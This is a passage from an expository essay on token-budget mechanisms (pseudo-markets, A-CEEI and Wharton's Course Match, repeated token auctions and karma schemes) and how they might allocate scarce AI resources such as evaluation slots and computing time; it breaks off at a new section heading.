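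The original pseudo-market is also hard to solve exactly. Vazirani and Yannakakis found a market with four people and four items in which every equilibrium contains irrational numbers, so a computer cannot express any equilibrium exactly in fractions. Liu, Tao and Yan (2026), in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium in a game with three players.

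An organizer can settle for an approximate answer. On a scale where each person's best item is worth 1 and their worst 0, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that brings everyone within about 0.076 of the best they could afford. It may let a participant with 100 tokens spend about 107.6. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the market's size. Other researchers have shown that the problem becomes PPAD-hard again below some smaller error, so there is probably a limit to how much this guarantee can improve. If participants only sort items into two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable, Vazirani and Yannakakis have a fast exact method, but the organizer then learns much less about what people want.

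These hardness results concern the worst possible inputs. They make it unlikely that anyone will find a method that is fast and precise for every set of preferences, but they don't mean that a particular school or hospital will have trouble. Budish and colleagues solved even their largest real course-allocation problems in under an hour on an ordinary laptop.

A market can have several sets of balancing prices, and Hylland and Zeckhauser note that some participants may do better under one set than another. An organizer who chose among the sets after seeing the reports could quietly favor someone. Publishing the algorithm in advance would be safer, possibly with some randomness so that participants can't predict which prices it will reach.

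### When tokens do better than the alternatives

Efficiency as used so far is a fairly weak standard, because it does not compare one person's gain with another's loss. Two papers from 2026 study how much total benefit tokens can deliver. Tokens show how much a person wants one item compared with another, but not how much they need the items overall, and both papers' answers depend on this basic limitation. If one department would benefit ten times as much as another from every project, both still have 100 tokens and will spend them in the same way.

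Cai, Li and Wu (2026), in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, compare having people spend tokens with having them waste something real, such as time in a queue. They measure the value people receive minus whatever those people waste to get it. Their motivating examples include organizations that ration computing time.

Tokens work badly when there is only one item. Suppose each of 100 people has a 1% chance of valuing it at 100 and otherwise values it at 1. Everybody prefers the item to nothing, so they all spend all their tokens and the market becomes a raffle, with an expected benefit of at most 1.99. Now suppose the organizer instead gives the item to the first person in a fixed order who claims to value it at 100, and makes that person waste effort worth 1. People who value the item at 1 gain nothing by lying, and the expected benefit is about 63. With many items, tokens can do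 better than this method, because each person has many chances to find an item that suits her unusually well, and tokens let her pursue it without wasting anything.

In the token scheme that Cai and colleagues study, people divide their budgets among the items, and each wins an item with a probability equal to their share of the tokens on it. (The organizer also adds a few tokens for everyone on every item, which ensures that an equilibrium exists.) If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, the better of the two methods delivers at least about a third of what the best possible scheme would. The proof divides the best scheme's benefit into a stable part K, which people can count on whatever their values turn out to be, and a part D that varies with luck. Tokens deliver a benefit T of at least about K/2, and selling each item separately for wasted effort delivers a benefit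 S of at least D. So

best possible benefit ≤ K + D ≤ 2T + S ≤ 3 × (the larger of T and S).

If items can partly replace one another, the guarantee falls to 1/3.80, or about 26%. It holds at every equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on which one participants reach. But it does not cover items that are worth more together, such as a test slot and a retest slot. It also requires each person's value for an item to be independent of their values for other items and of everyone else's values, which seems unlikely for departments that all depend on the same assistant. Equal budgets are best when the organizer has the same expectations about every participant's values. Otherwise the best budgets vary from person to person, and the organizer needs to know the likely values to set them.

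In *Targeting Without Transfers*, Tokarski (2026) studies when equal budgets give the highest total welfare if neither money nor waste is allowed. The model assumes a very large population in which each person knows only their own values. Equal budgets tend to do best when the people who need the items most are also the pickiest about which one they get. One example is a market where the items are equally plentiful and values are independent and uniformly distributed.

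When needier people are less picky, the organizer can sometimes do better by rewarding flexibility. For example, a computing center could offer users either 10 hours on a machine of their choice or 7 hours on each of two machines. A well-funded lab that needs one particular chip would take the 10 hours, while a small group that needs any computing time at all would take the 14 hours across two machines. However, some users would end up with hours on a machine they like less and would gain by swapping. To judge whether this is worthwhile, the organizer needs evidence of how need is related to pickiness. Tokarski cites research that found poorer applicants for affordable housing to be less selective, but this may not be true of users of an AI system.

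Tokarski's results also complicate the idea of giving more tokens to the people whom a system affects most. An organizer can generally achieve more by giving each group its own supply, with more of the items that the group values unusually highly. Peysakhovich and Kroer are more favorable to unequal budgets. They show that raising a disadvantaged group's budget keeps the market efficient and strategyproof in the large, whereas forcing the groups to receive similar items preserves neither property. The two findings are compatible because an efficient market can still fall short of the highest total welfare.

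### Which decisions about AI suit this market

Computing time suits this approach best because it is both scarce and divisible. Priority in a queue also works, since each participant needs only one place and can buy a chance at an early one. If a developer can run only a few evaluations before a release, or customize a model for only a few groups, stakeholders could buy those slots. Some would want several slots that are worth more together, which calls for A-CEEI.

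An organizer may want to add limits, such as allowing companies at most two of five evaluation slots. *Constrained Pseudo-Market Equilibrium* (Echenique, Miralles and Zhang, 2020) handles such limits by pricing them. A company would pay for the slot and for using part of the companies' quota, while a patients' group would pay only for the slot. Participants who face the same limits and have equal budgets still don't envy one another, but a company might envy the patients' group.

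Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that people care only about what they receive themselves, and this may often be false for AI. A patients' group could reasonably object to what a company does with its computing time, however fairly the company bought it. Similarly, if institutions bid for places in the answers of the chatbot that advises students on degrees, the market would measure how much each institution wants a place, but the students would have no say unless they had tokens too.

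Buying with equal budgets does not suit a rule that binds every user, such as one requiring plain-language notes. The price of a scarce item rises until demand no longer exceeds supply, but one group's use of plain-language notes leaves no less for another, so there is no shortage for a price to correct. If the hospital charged for the rule anyway, each group that favors it could wait for another to pay. Doctors who dislike plain language could decline to buy the rule, as they could with a scarce item, but they would still have to follow it if somebody else bought it.

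## What course allocation has shown

Many business schools let students compete for scarce course seats with tokens, usually called bid points. Researchers have surveyed these students, run an experiment with them, and searched their data for cases where students could have gained by misreporting their preferences, so more is known about token budgets in course allocation than in any other setting. However, most of the schools used an auction rather than a pseudo-market.

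### Auctions with worthless leftovers

In the simplest version, which the University of Michigan's business school used, each student divides a fixed budget among the courses she wants. A computer ranks the bids for all courses in one list and works down from the highest. It honors a bid if the course still has a seat and the student still has room in her schedule. *Course Bidding at Business Schools* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2010) lists Columbia, Yale, Princeton and Northwestern among the users of similar systems.

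Someone who loses an ordinary auction can spend her money on something else. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) points out that a student who loses a course auction may graduate with a large budget of useless tokens. Her only reason to bid less on one course is to save tokens for another, so her bid depends on what she expects other students to bid and is a poor guide to how much she wants the course.

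The auction treats bids as a guide to students' preferences, because the computer handles each student's highest bids first. But students bid strategically, and the schools knew it. According to Sönmez and Ünver, Columbia and Berkeley advised students to "bid a token point or two" on a course they didn't expect to fill up and save the rest of their points.

Sönmez and Ünver show how this advice can backfire. Suppose a student has 1,001 tokens and can take five of six courses. She values her favorite at 150 and each of the others at 100. She is sure that her favorite won't fill up, so she bids 1 token on it. She thinks a bid of 200 on any other course has a 70% chance of winning and a bid of 250 has an 80% chance. Her best plan is to bid 200 on all five of the other courses, for an expected value of 474.8, compared with 470 if she bids 250 on four of them.

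But she has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of winning all five. If she does, her schedule is full before the computer reaches her bid of 1, and she misses her favorite course even though it has empty seats. Any other plan would still have been worse on average.

Their remedy is to ask students for a ranking as well as bids. Each student requests her top-ranked courses, and the places in each course go provisionally to the highest bidders. Rejected students request their next choices, and this repeats until no one is rejected. The student above would request her favorite first and keep it. If her bids don't affect prices, she has no reason to lie in her ranking, but she still has to guess how to divide her tokens.

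Krishna and Ünver (2005), in *A Field Experiment on Course Bidding at Business Schools*, measured how much difference this would make at Michigan. In spring 2004, 535 students bid on 135 classes. Within hours of the deadline, each student received an email asking for a ranking of the classes they had bid on, and 489 replied. For 375 of them, the ranking did not match the order of their bids. (Some mismatches may come from tied bids, which a lottery put in order.)

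Krishna and Ünver then recalculated everyone's schedule from the same bids plus the rankings. Of the 489 students, 101 got a clearly better schedule, 2 got a clearly worse one, and 366 got the same one. The other 20 cases were unclear. Krishna and Ünver used a cautious standard, counting a schedule as better only if it had at least as many credits and every replacement was a class the student ranked higher. However, students might have bid differently if they had known the school would also use their rankings. Some of the 101 could also have fixed their schedules during Michigan's two-week add/drop period.

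### The Harvard draft

Harvard Business School has allocated courses through a draft, without tokens. Students rank the courses, and a computer goes from student to student, assigning one course at a time, much as sports teams draft players. Everyone gets the same number of turns instead of the same budget.

A draft also rewards lying. If a student's favorite course is unpopular, she should rank a popular one above it, because her favorite will probably still have seats on her next turn. Researchers compared Harvard students' submitted rankings with their true preferences and found that students did misreport, causing meaningful losses.

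Even so, students could expect to do better in the draft than if each, in random order, had chosen a whole schedule at once. Under that procedure, a student who chooses early will take a fifth course she barely cares about, even if it is the first choice of someone who chooses later. The procedure is strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by lying about their preferences, so an organizer who judged mechanisms only by that property would have chosen it over the draft.

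### The Wharton experiment

The Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, ran a more elaborate auction. After the first round of bids, students could buy and sell seats in eight more rounds. The results were unfair and inefficient enough that the school set up a committee to look for alternatives.

One candidate was A-CEEI, the pseudo-market in which students with nearly equal budgets buy bundles of courses. Nobody had used it before. In theory, it requires each student's ranking of every possible schedule, but Wharton had hundreds of millions of possible schedules in a semester, so students would have to give much simpler reports. Budish and Kessler tested whether those reports would be accurate enough.

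In late 2011, 132 Wharton students came to a computer lab in eight groups. They chose from 25 real courses with three to five seats each, once through the auction and once through A-CEEI. For A-CEEI, they had ten minutes to rate the courses from 1 to 100. They could also add or subtract value for taking two particular courses together. Afterwards they saw up to 19 pairs of complete schedules and chose the one they preferred in each pair.

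Budish and Kessler were testing whether people could describe their own preferences, so they could not use the common method of giving participants artificial preferences and paying them according to the results. Instead, they treated participants' direct choices between schedules as the truth and checked the ratings against those choices.

| Number of students | A-CEEI better | Auction better | Same or unclear |
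|---|---|---|---|
| Own schedule, judged by direct choices | 56 | 42 | 34 |
| Own schedule, judged by ratings | 79 | 35 | 18 |
| Less envy of others, judged by direct choices | 40 | 23 | 69 |
| Less envy of others, judged by ratings | 35 | 4 | 93 |

When students chose directly between schedules, more preferred the one from A-CEEI, but a lead this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time if the two systems were equally good. The result looks stronger by group, since most students preferred A-CEEI in six of the eight groups and the other two were tied. The evidence on envy is also somewhat stronger, as a difference that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time under the same assumption.

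Based on the ratings, A-CEEI would have beaten the auction by 44 students instead of 14 if students had described their preferences perfectly, so reporting mistakes eliminated about two-thirds of its lead.

Students in the lab did not get to keep the schedules, so their choices had no real consequences. They took part for a chance at one of two $250 prizes per session. Budish and Kessler argue that careless answers would tend to hide an advantage for A-CEEI rather than create one, which seems right. They can't entirely rule out that students who disliked the auction put less effort into it, although participants' opinion of the auction was about the same as the whole student body's.

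### Where the reports went wrong

Students' ratings agreed with their direct choices in 84% of comparisons, and in 92% of those where the student strongly preferred one schedule. Large errors were rare, but three-quarters of the students contradicted themselves at least once.

Students had the most trouble saying *how much* they preferred one course to another. In some comparisons, the order of a student's courses is enough to show which schedule she should prefer, as when her first, third and fifth choices are set against her second, fourth and sixth. In others, such as her first and sixth choices against her third and fourth, the answer depends on how much she prefers some courses to others. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in these comparisons. These comparisons also tended to be closer, but the difference was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler allowed for that.

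This is a problem for token schemes in general, because the main reason to use tokens instead of rankings is to learn how strongly people feel. If a hospital asks its nurses to rate four evaluation slots out of 100, it can probably trust the order of the slots more than the scores themselves.

The form itself caused some errors. The median student made no adjustments for pairs of courses. Some students seemed to want at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday but had no way to say so on the form. The committee decided against a richer form because it thought students would find it too complicated.

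Students with above-average grades contradicted themselves slightly less often, though the evidence is weak. If it holds up, equal budgets give somewhat more influence to people who are better at reporting their preferences. But A-CEEI may have removed a different inequality. Women at Wharton gave the real auction an average rating of 4.28 out of 7, compared with 4.95 from men, while Budish and Kessler found no such gap in how much participants liked A-CEEI.

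Participants also felt they understood A-CEEI less well than the auction and had less control over the result. They saw their schedules but not the prices. When Wharton adopted the system, it showed students the prices, and some told the committee's chair that this helped them understand why they "got what [they] got". The school also trained students to express the strength of their preferences, and let them look further down the list of schedules that their ratings implied.

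### Course Match

Wharton introduced its version of A-CEEI, called Course Match, in fall 2013. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's first year, when it served about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester.

In theory, A-CEEI may put a few too many students in a course, but a real classroom has a fixed number of seats. Course Match therefore worked in three stages:

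1. It searched for prices at which demand roughly matched supply. In spring 2014 this took seven servers 48 hours, and they solved about 4.5 billion small optimization problems.
2. It raised the prices of overfull courses until every class fit in its room.
3. The higher prices left some empty seats in courses that people wanted. The system went through the students in a fixed order and let each spend up to 10% more than their budget, but only on seats that were still open.

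Empty seats in courses with a positive price made up only 0.19% of the total value of all seats in the fall and 0.07% in the spring. These figures don't show whether the seats went to the right students, but other measures were also better than in the last year of the auction.

| Measure | Auction, 2012–13 | Course Match, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year students with none of the 20 most expensive courses (fall) | 32% | 13% |
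| Second-year students with three or more of them (fall) | 5% | 0% |
| Inequality in the cost of second-year schedules (fall) | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Inequality in the cost of second-year schedules (spring) | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Students who rated the system effective | 24% | 53% |
| Students satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Students who thought the allocation was fair | 28% | 65% |

The inequality figures are Gini coefficients, which run from 0 if everyone's schedule costs the same to 1 if one student holds everything of value. Some of the improvement comes from the design itself, because Course Match gives students in the same year nearly equal budgets and lets nobody exceed theirs by more than 10%, so the figures for the most popular courses are probably more informative.

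Nobody knows how much envy Course Match removed in practice. The only direct evidence comes from the lab experiment, because Budish and colleagues had students' bids from the auction years but not the true preferences they needed to compare Course Match with the auction.

The survey results are impressive, but comparing Course Match with the auction's last year makes the improvement look larger. The share of students who rated the auction effective had fallen from 43% in 2011 to 24% in 2013, and by then Wharton had announced that it was switching systems. Course Match scored 29 percentage points higher than the auction did in 2013, but only 10 points higher than it did in 2011. Budish also has a financial interest in the technology through Cognomos, a company Wharton spun out to commercialize it, so a replication by researchers with no stake would be useful.

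Wharton gave second-year students larger budgets than first-year students, as it had under the auction, a practice accepted in the school's culture. A developer who wanted to give some groups of stakeholders more tokens than others could not count on the same acceptance.

### A faster algorithm

Course Match was too slow for anyone to test whether lying paid off, since that requires solving the same market thousands of times with slightly different reports. The algorithm that Budish and colleagues published in 2023 made such tests possible. It works as follows:

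1. Give each student a random starting budget, for example between 101 and 103 tokens, and set every price to zero.
2. At the current prices, look for small changes to the budgets, of at most one token up or down, that bring demand as close as possible to supply.
3. If demand matches supply, stop. Otherwise, raise the prices of overfull courses, lower the positive prices of courses with empty seats, and go back to step 2.

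On one real problem, the algorithm found an exact match in less than a minute, while the previous commercial software had not found one after four hours. The algorithm has found an exact match for every real problem that Budish and colleagues tried, although no theorem guarantees that one exists. When it finds one, a school doesn't need the second and third stages of Course Match.

The speed comes mostly from step 2, but that step also makes budgets depend partly on what students report, so a student might get a favorable adjustment by lying. To limit this, Budish and colleagues barred the algorithm from adjusting budgets in a way that leaves a student envying someone who drew a lower starting budget. With this rule, the mechanism is strategyproof in the large, but that guarantee means little at the size of a real school.

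### The search for profitable lies

Budish and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches for lies that would benefit a student. It takes a real student's ratings as her true preferences, raises or lowers her rating for one course at a time, and solves the market again to see whether she does better. It keeps the best change and tries to improve on it. Promising lies then have to pass repeated statistical tests over at least 200 runs in total.

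They ran the search on data from three business schools, with and without the envy rule, and on the Harvard draft for comparison. The table shows how many profitable lies the program found when a student knows everyone else's ratings but not the random starting budgets, with the average gain in brackets. The third rule in the table is a repair they added after seeing the first results.

| School | No envy rule | Original envy rule | Repaired envy rule | Harvard draft |
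|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small school, about 150 students | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Business school, about 500 students | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |
| Ivy League school, about 500 students | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |

At two schools, the program found almost no profitable lies. At the third, some students could gain a lot by lying, even under the original envy rule. Students who knew only the general pattern of their classmates' preferences could still profit. The program found 11 successful lies in that case, with an average gain of 4.7%. Budish and colleagues had worked on the project for more than a year without foreseeing the trick it found.

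In an example that explains this, two students, Alice and Bob, both want the last seat in a computer science course. Alice also wants to do independent research with her advisor, which she values even more. Research places are unlimited, so they cost nothing. Bob's second choice is an economics course that is cheap but already full.

If Bob doesn't get the computer science seat, he will have enough tokens left to ask for economics, which would then have one student too many. The algorithm avoids this by adjusting the budgets so that Bob can afford the computer science seat and Alice can't. It can do this even if Alice drew the higher starting budget, because she prefers her research place to Bob's computer science seat and so doesn't envy him.

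Now suppose Alice pretends to prefer computer science to research. According to her ratings, she would envy Bob if he got the seat. Whenever her starting budget is higher than his, the envy rule stops the algorithm from pushing her budget below his, so she has a better chance of getting the seat. She still gets her research place because it's free. The lie works only because of the envy rule, which was supposed to discourage lying. It never hurts her, and she needs to know very little about the other students to use it.

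The repair changes the algorithm's envy check, which now tests whether Alice would prefer Bob's courses *plus any free courses she likes* to her own. Budish and colleagues call an allocation that passes this stricter test *contested-envy free*, because the test covers only competition for courses with a positive price. Alice would rather have computer science and research than research alone, so the test protects her even when she is honest, and she no longer gains by understating her interest in research.

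With the repair, the number of profitable lies at the third school fell from 15 to 1, and the remaining one was worth almost nothing. When students knew only the general pattern of preferences, the program found no profitable lies. It found a different trick when Budish and colleagues simplified the preferences for closer study. A student can ask for a cheap course that is already full. To avoid overfilling it, the algorithm then has to give her the course she really wants. This can backfire if the cheap course turns out to have a free seat.

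These results are encouraging but don't prove that students can't gain by lying. The program tried only fairly simple lies by one student at a time, not coordinated lies by groups, and it used just five samples to decide which lies to pursue. Budish and colleagues don't know why the third school was easier to manipulate, although they note that two of its courses cost more than some students' entire budgets. A mechanism that passed these tests at two schools may fail them at another.

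The faster algorithm might also help with the errors students make when reporting their preferences. Soumalias and others use neural networks to learn these preferences, and Budish and colleagues say the time needed to find prices is a major bottleneck for that approach.

### What carries over to AI

Suppose a developer lets a few hundred outside groups compete for slots to test a model before its release. Course allocation suggests that the developer should have a computer find prices and then buy slots for the groups, rather than auction the slots for tokens that expire, because bidders in an auction would have to guess one another's bids. The developer should also publish the prices. Before launching the system, it should use realistic data to search for ways that groups could gain by lying about their preferences, and it should repeat the search whenever it changes the algorithm.

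If stakeholders reported their preferences honestly, the developer could also see what to supply more of. Budish, Cachon and colleagues give the example of two full courses with 60 students each. Without limits on class size, 200 students would have taken one and 20 the other. This difference shows up in students' preference ratings but not in enrollment figures. In the same way, a developer could learn that many groups wanted to test the model's medical advice but had settled for something else.

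A mechanism for sharing influence over AI behavior would lack several things that helped at Wharton, where students choose courses for themselves and live with the result. Someone who rates test slots on behalf of 100 nurses first has to find out what the nurses want, and if she gets it wrong, the mistake mostly affects them.

Students also use the system every semester, and they can read course descriptions and ask people who took the courses last year. A patients' group might fill in the form only once, for a kind of test that nobody has run before. Since Wharton students made so many mistakes with familiar courses, the patients' group would probably make more.

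A university knows who its students are, whereas the developer of a public chatbot would have to solve the identity problem first.

Some stakeholders would also be much better at cheating than students. Few students would write a program to simulate the whole market to get into one course, but a company that wanted early access to a model could afford to, and could use AI agents to do the work. If the developer published its algorithm and past prices, the company could run much the same search as Budish and colleagues, probably with more computing power and more complicated lies. Cheating would be even easier in a small market, such as a hospital with a dozen departments.

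Course Match also avoids the question of saving tokens, which AI stakeholders would have to face. Wharton cancels unspent tokens at the end of each semester, partly so that students don't have to work out how many to save. That is reasonable for a two-year degree, but a group that cares about how an AI system behaves may want to save its tokens for a decision several years away.

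## Spending one budget over many rounds

Repeated rounds can replace money if the organizer lets people keep unspent tokens from one round to the next. People can't reuse a token in later rounds once they spend it, so they have a reason to hold back when they don't much care about the current decision.

Suppose cardiology and surgery both want a hospital's one evening slot for testing changes to its AI assistant. Each has an even chance of an urgent need on any day. The slot is worth 5 to a department with an urgent need and 1 otherwise. If the hospital assigns the slot by coin toss every day, each department's total benefit over 40 days averages 60.

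Under a quota based on Jackson and Sonnenschein's idea of linking decisions, each department gets 20 tokens for the 40 days and hands one over whenever it claims an urgent need. If only one department claims an urgent need, it wins; otherwise a coin toss decides. If both are honest, each gets a benefit of about 80. If cardiology instead claims an urgent need on each of the first 20 days, it gets about 45 from those days but only 15 from the rest, when it has no tokens left. Its total of 60 is no better than if a coin toss decided every day.

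*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Engelmann and Grimm tested a quota of 20 tokens over 40 periods with real people, who came close to the largest possible gains. But in the paper's own simulations, setting the quota at about half or double the right size lost roughly half of the possible gain.

### The repeated token auction

With an auction, the organizer doesn't need to know how often urgent needs arise, because participants decide for themselves how much each round is worth. The standard version works as follows:

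1. Each participant receives tokens equal to their share times the number of rounds, T. With 100 rounds, someone with a quarter share gets 25 tokens.
2. In each round, participants submit sealed bids, which can't exceed their balances.
3. The highest bidder gets the item and pays her bid. Nobody else pays.
4. The organizer subtracts the payment from the winner's balance, and the next round begins.

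Researchers judge the result against a participant's *ideal utility*, the utility she would get if she had no competition but could take the item only as often as her share allows. With a quarter share and 100 rounds, she would take it in the 25 rounds when she values it most. Using this benchmark doesn't require comparing her needs with anyone else's, which is sensible because researchers can't tell from tokens who needs the item more overall.

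Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer proved that in a long series each participant can secure about half of her ideal utility, whatever the others do. Suppose she bids 2 tokens in each of her favorite rounds and nothing in the others. Her 25 tokens pay for 12 wins, or about half of the rounds she wants. Her rivals don't know which rounds those are, so to block her they would have to bid at least 2 tokens in round after round. Together they have 75 tokens, enough for 37 rounds. She can still win about 63% of her favorite rounds, which is more than she can afford. If she bid less, she could afford more wins, but her rivals could also block her with fewer tokens.

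Some uses of an item take several rounds, such as a test that needs the same machines for a week. The plain auction handles these badly because someone can reserve many rounds for few tokens when there is little competition, then shut out more urgent requests later. In *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023) restore the guarantee of one half by charging at least 2 tokens per round for longer reservations. They also prove that no mechanism without money can guarantee everyone more than half in this setting.

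### Stronger guarantees and their assumptions

More is possible if each use takes one round, but participants still can't all get their ideal utility. Suppose many participants with equal shares each need the item at random, just often enough to use up their share. In some rounds several of them will need it at once, and in others nobody will, so even an organizer who knew everyone's needs could give each participant only about 63% (1 − 1/e) of her ideal utility.

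*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) raised the guarantee from 50% to about 59% by having the participant randomize her bids. If she always bids 2 tokens, her rivals know exactly what they have to beat, so she does better to draw each bid at random between 0 and about 2.4. The paper also shows that no strategy that draws every bid from the same distribution can guarantee more than 60%.

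*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) gets past that limit, to 62.5%, by simplifying the auction. Participants only say whether they want the item, and the organizer picks one of those who do at random. If k people ask, the winner pays 8/3 × k/(k + 1) tokens, or 1.33 if she was the only one and 1.78 if she had one rival. A participant secures the guarantee by asking in her favorite rounds. However, if everyone does this, they have tokens left over, so each could gain by asking more often. With equal shares, raising prices by about 2% removes that incentive. The guarantee then falls to 61%, although everyone gets at least 63% if they all follow the strategy.

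An earlier design, from *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), also guarantees everyone at least 63% when all follow the recommended strategy, but it guarantees a participant only 50% if the others collude against them.

*A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) returns to the plain auction but lets bids depend on the participant's balance and the number of rounds left. Each participant can then secure a *fair floor*. With equal shares, this floor is what she would get if everyone's needs followed the same pattern as hers and the item always went to whoever valued it most.

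The table applies these guarantees to one of four participants with equal shares. It shows her average benefit per 100 rounds in a very long series.

| Guarantee | Her values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Her value is 1 in a quarter of rounds and 0 in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 50% of ideal utility | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 59% of ideal utility | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| 62.5% of ideal utility | 13.7 | 15.6 |
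| Fair floor | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| Ideal utility, for comparison | 21.9 | 25.0 |

If her needs vary only moderately, the original guarantee is worse for her than taking turns. But the guarantee holds even against rivals who care only about hurting her, and she would usually do better against rivals who want the item for themselves.

Csóka also uses the fair floor to derive a bound on the auction's inefficiency. If everyone bids in their own best interest, no other way of allocating the item could improve every participant's expected benefit by more than a factor of 1.283. The number comes from a theorem in Csóka's earlier *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025), where participants had to report how their values vary, whereas in the new auction they only bid. The bound doesn't rule out an alternative that would help one participant greatly and the others slightly.

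The 1.283 bound also holds only in the limit of many rounds. With the constants in Csóka's proof, the participant in the table's first column has no guaranteed benefit until after about 3,100 rounds, or 60 years of weekly auctions. The auction may well perform much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show it.

These results also all assume that a participant's needs are independent from round to round and unrelated to other people's. That seems doubtful for AI. When a developer releases a new model, many groups will want to test it in the same week. If rivals can guess when a participant's need will be high, they can save their tokens for those rounds, and then the argument for even the 50% guarantee no longer works.

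### Making a budget last

Few nurses will want to work out bids from a theorem. Online advertisers also have to spread a budget over many auctions, though in real money, and their software often does this by *pacing*. It multiplies each round's value by the same factor to get a bid, and adjusts the factor so that the budget lasts.

Suppose cardiology has 100 tokens for ten weekly auctions, and the highest rival bid is always 20. The table compares cardiology's results when it bids 6 times its value and when it bids 3 times its value.

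| Week | Value to cardiology | Bid at 6 × value | Balance afterwards | Bid at 3 × value | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36, wins | 64 | 18 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 30, wins | 34 | 15 | 100 |
| 3 | 7 | 34 (all it has), wins | 0 | 21, wins | 79 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 79 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 24, wins | 55 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 55 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30, wins | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 25 |
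| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 24, wins | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 (all it has) | 1 |
| **Total value won** | | **18** | | **33** | |

With the higher factor, cardiology wins three ordinary weeks and then has to sit out its most important one.

Cardiology can't know in advance that 3 is a good factor, but software can learn it by aiming to spend 10 tokens a week. The software lowers the factor after spending more than that and raises it after spending less. The factor also needs an upper limit. Tokens are worthless outside the auction, so without a limit the software could keep raising its bids after a run of losses and then spend the whole budget in a few rounds.

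*To Spend or to Gain* (Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) adapts pacing to auctions in which participants also earn tokens. Its bidding software compares the tokens it spends with the tokens it receives, since there is no fixed budget to use up. The paper proves that the software bids close to optimally in the long run if rivals' bids follow a stable pattern. It also proves that if everybody uses the software, nobody gains much by switching to another strategy. This second proof requires many simultaneous auctions in which the same two participants rarely meet, so it would not cover four groups in a hospital, who would meet in every auction.

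### Karma

A participant who spends a one-off budget too early cannot bid in the remaining rounds. In a *karma* scheme, the organizer divides each winner's payment among the participants, so people earn tokens by letting others go first. If cardiology and three other departments split every payment equally, cardiology would receive 5 tokens a week after running out and could outbid its rivals again after five weeks.

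*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) simulates a population whose members meet in pairs and bid tokens for priority. When members cared enough about the future, the outcome was nearly as good as if a planner had known everyone's needs and always given priority to the member with the more urgent need. When members cared less about the future, they did better if payments were shared among the whole population than if the losing bidder received them, because fewer members were short of tokens when an urgent need came up.

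In another simulation, most members had urgent needs 10% of the time, but one in ten had them half the time. This minority won 44% of its contests, whereas the planner would have given it 68%. Karma therefore gives people little reason to exaggerate how often they have urgent needs, but nothing extra goes to a group whose needs are more frequent. If a hospital thinks chronically ill patients deserve more influence, it has to give them a larger share of each payment.

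The 2024 experiment tested karma with 400 people recruited online, in groups of 20. Each person began with 9 tokens and played 50 rounds against random opponents. Winning an ordinary round earned 1 point, while winning an urgent one earned 5 points in half the groups and 9 in the other half, where urgent rounds were rarer. Participants were paid according to their scores.

Nineteen of the 20 groups beat the average score of random allocation. The median gain was about 5% in the groups with frequent urgent rounds and 9% in the others. A planner who knew everyone's needs could have gained about 33% and 50%, so people captured less than a fifth of what was possible. Their main mistake was to bid too much in ordinary rounds. Restricting them to bidding either nothing or half their balance made no significant difference overall, which suggests that an organizer can keep the bidding simple.

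Most participants benefited. When participants are ranked by how well they did, only the bottom tenth did worse than the same tenth would have under random allocation. Most of that tenth had stopped playing, so the computer entered bids of zero for them. Stakeholders who lost interest in a real scheme would also do badly, whereas a rota would still give them their turn.

An organizer could also directly record who has lent what. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, study shared computing pools in which participants who lend capacity early get priority in recouping it later. They show that a rule treating participants alike can combine this priority with either efficiency or strategyproofness, but not both.

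### Hoarding, token supply and deadlines

With one-off budgets, a group can gain power by waiting. A group that holds 100 of 400 tokens and waits until the others have spent 200 will hold half of what is left. Hoarding can also happen under karma. When Elokda and colleagues mixed patient and impatient members in their simulations, the patient ones bid slightly less, built up larger balances and won more often. A small tax on balances, shared equally among everyone, largely removed the difference. The tax rose steeply, from half a token on a balance of 10 to 2 tokens on a balance of 20. For AI, the drawback of such a tax is that it also penalizes a group saving for one decision it cares about deeply.

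If an organizer doubles every token balance, people can double their bids and nothing else changes. The total number of tokens does matter if they come in whole units and most people hold only one or two, because people then can't show how much they care. Issuing new tokens partway through can be unfair to savers. If one group has 200 tokens and another has 100, giving each 100 more cuts the first group's advantage from 2:1 to 3:2. Groups that expect this will spend sooner.

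If tokens expire, everyone can bid all they have left in the last round, so the item goes to whoever has the most tokens, however little they need it. In the karma experiment, gains in the second half were about the same as in the first, so this problem seems small over 50 rounds. It could be much worse if stakeholders make only four decisions a year and their tokens expire every December.

### Feeding America

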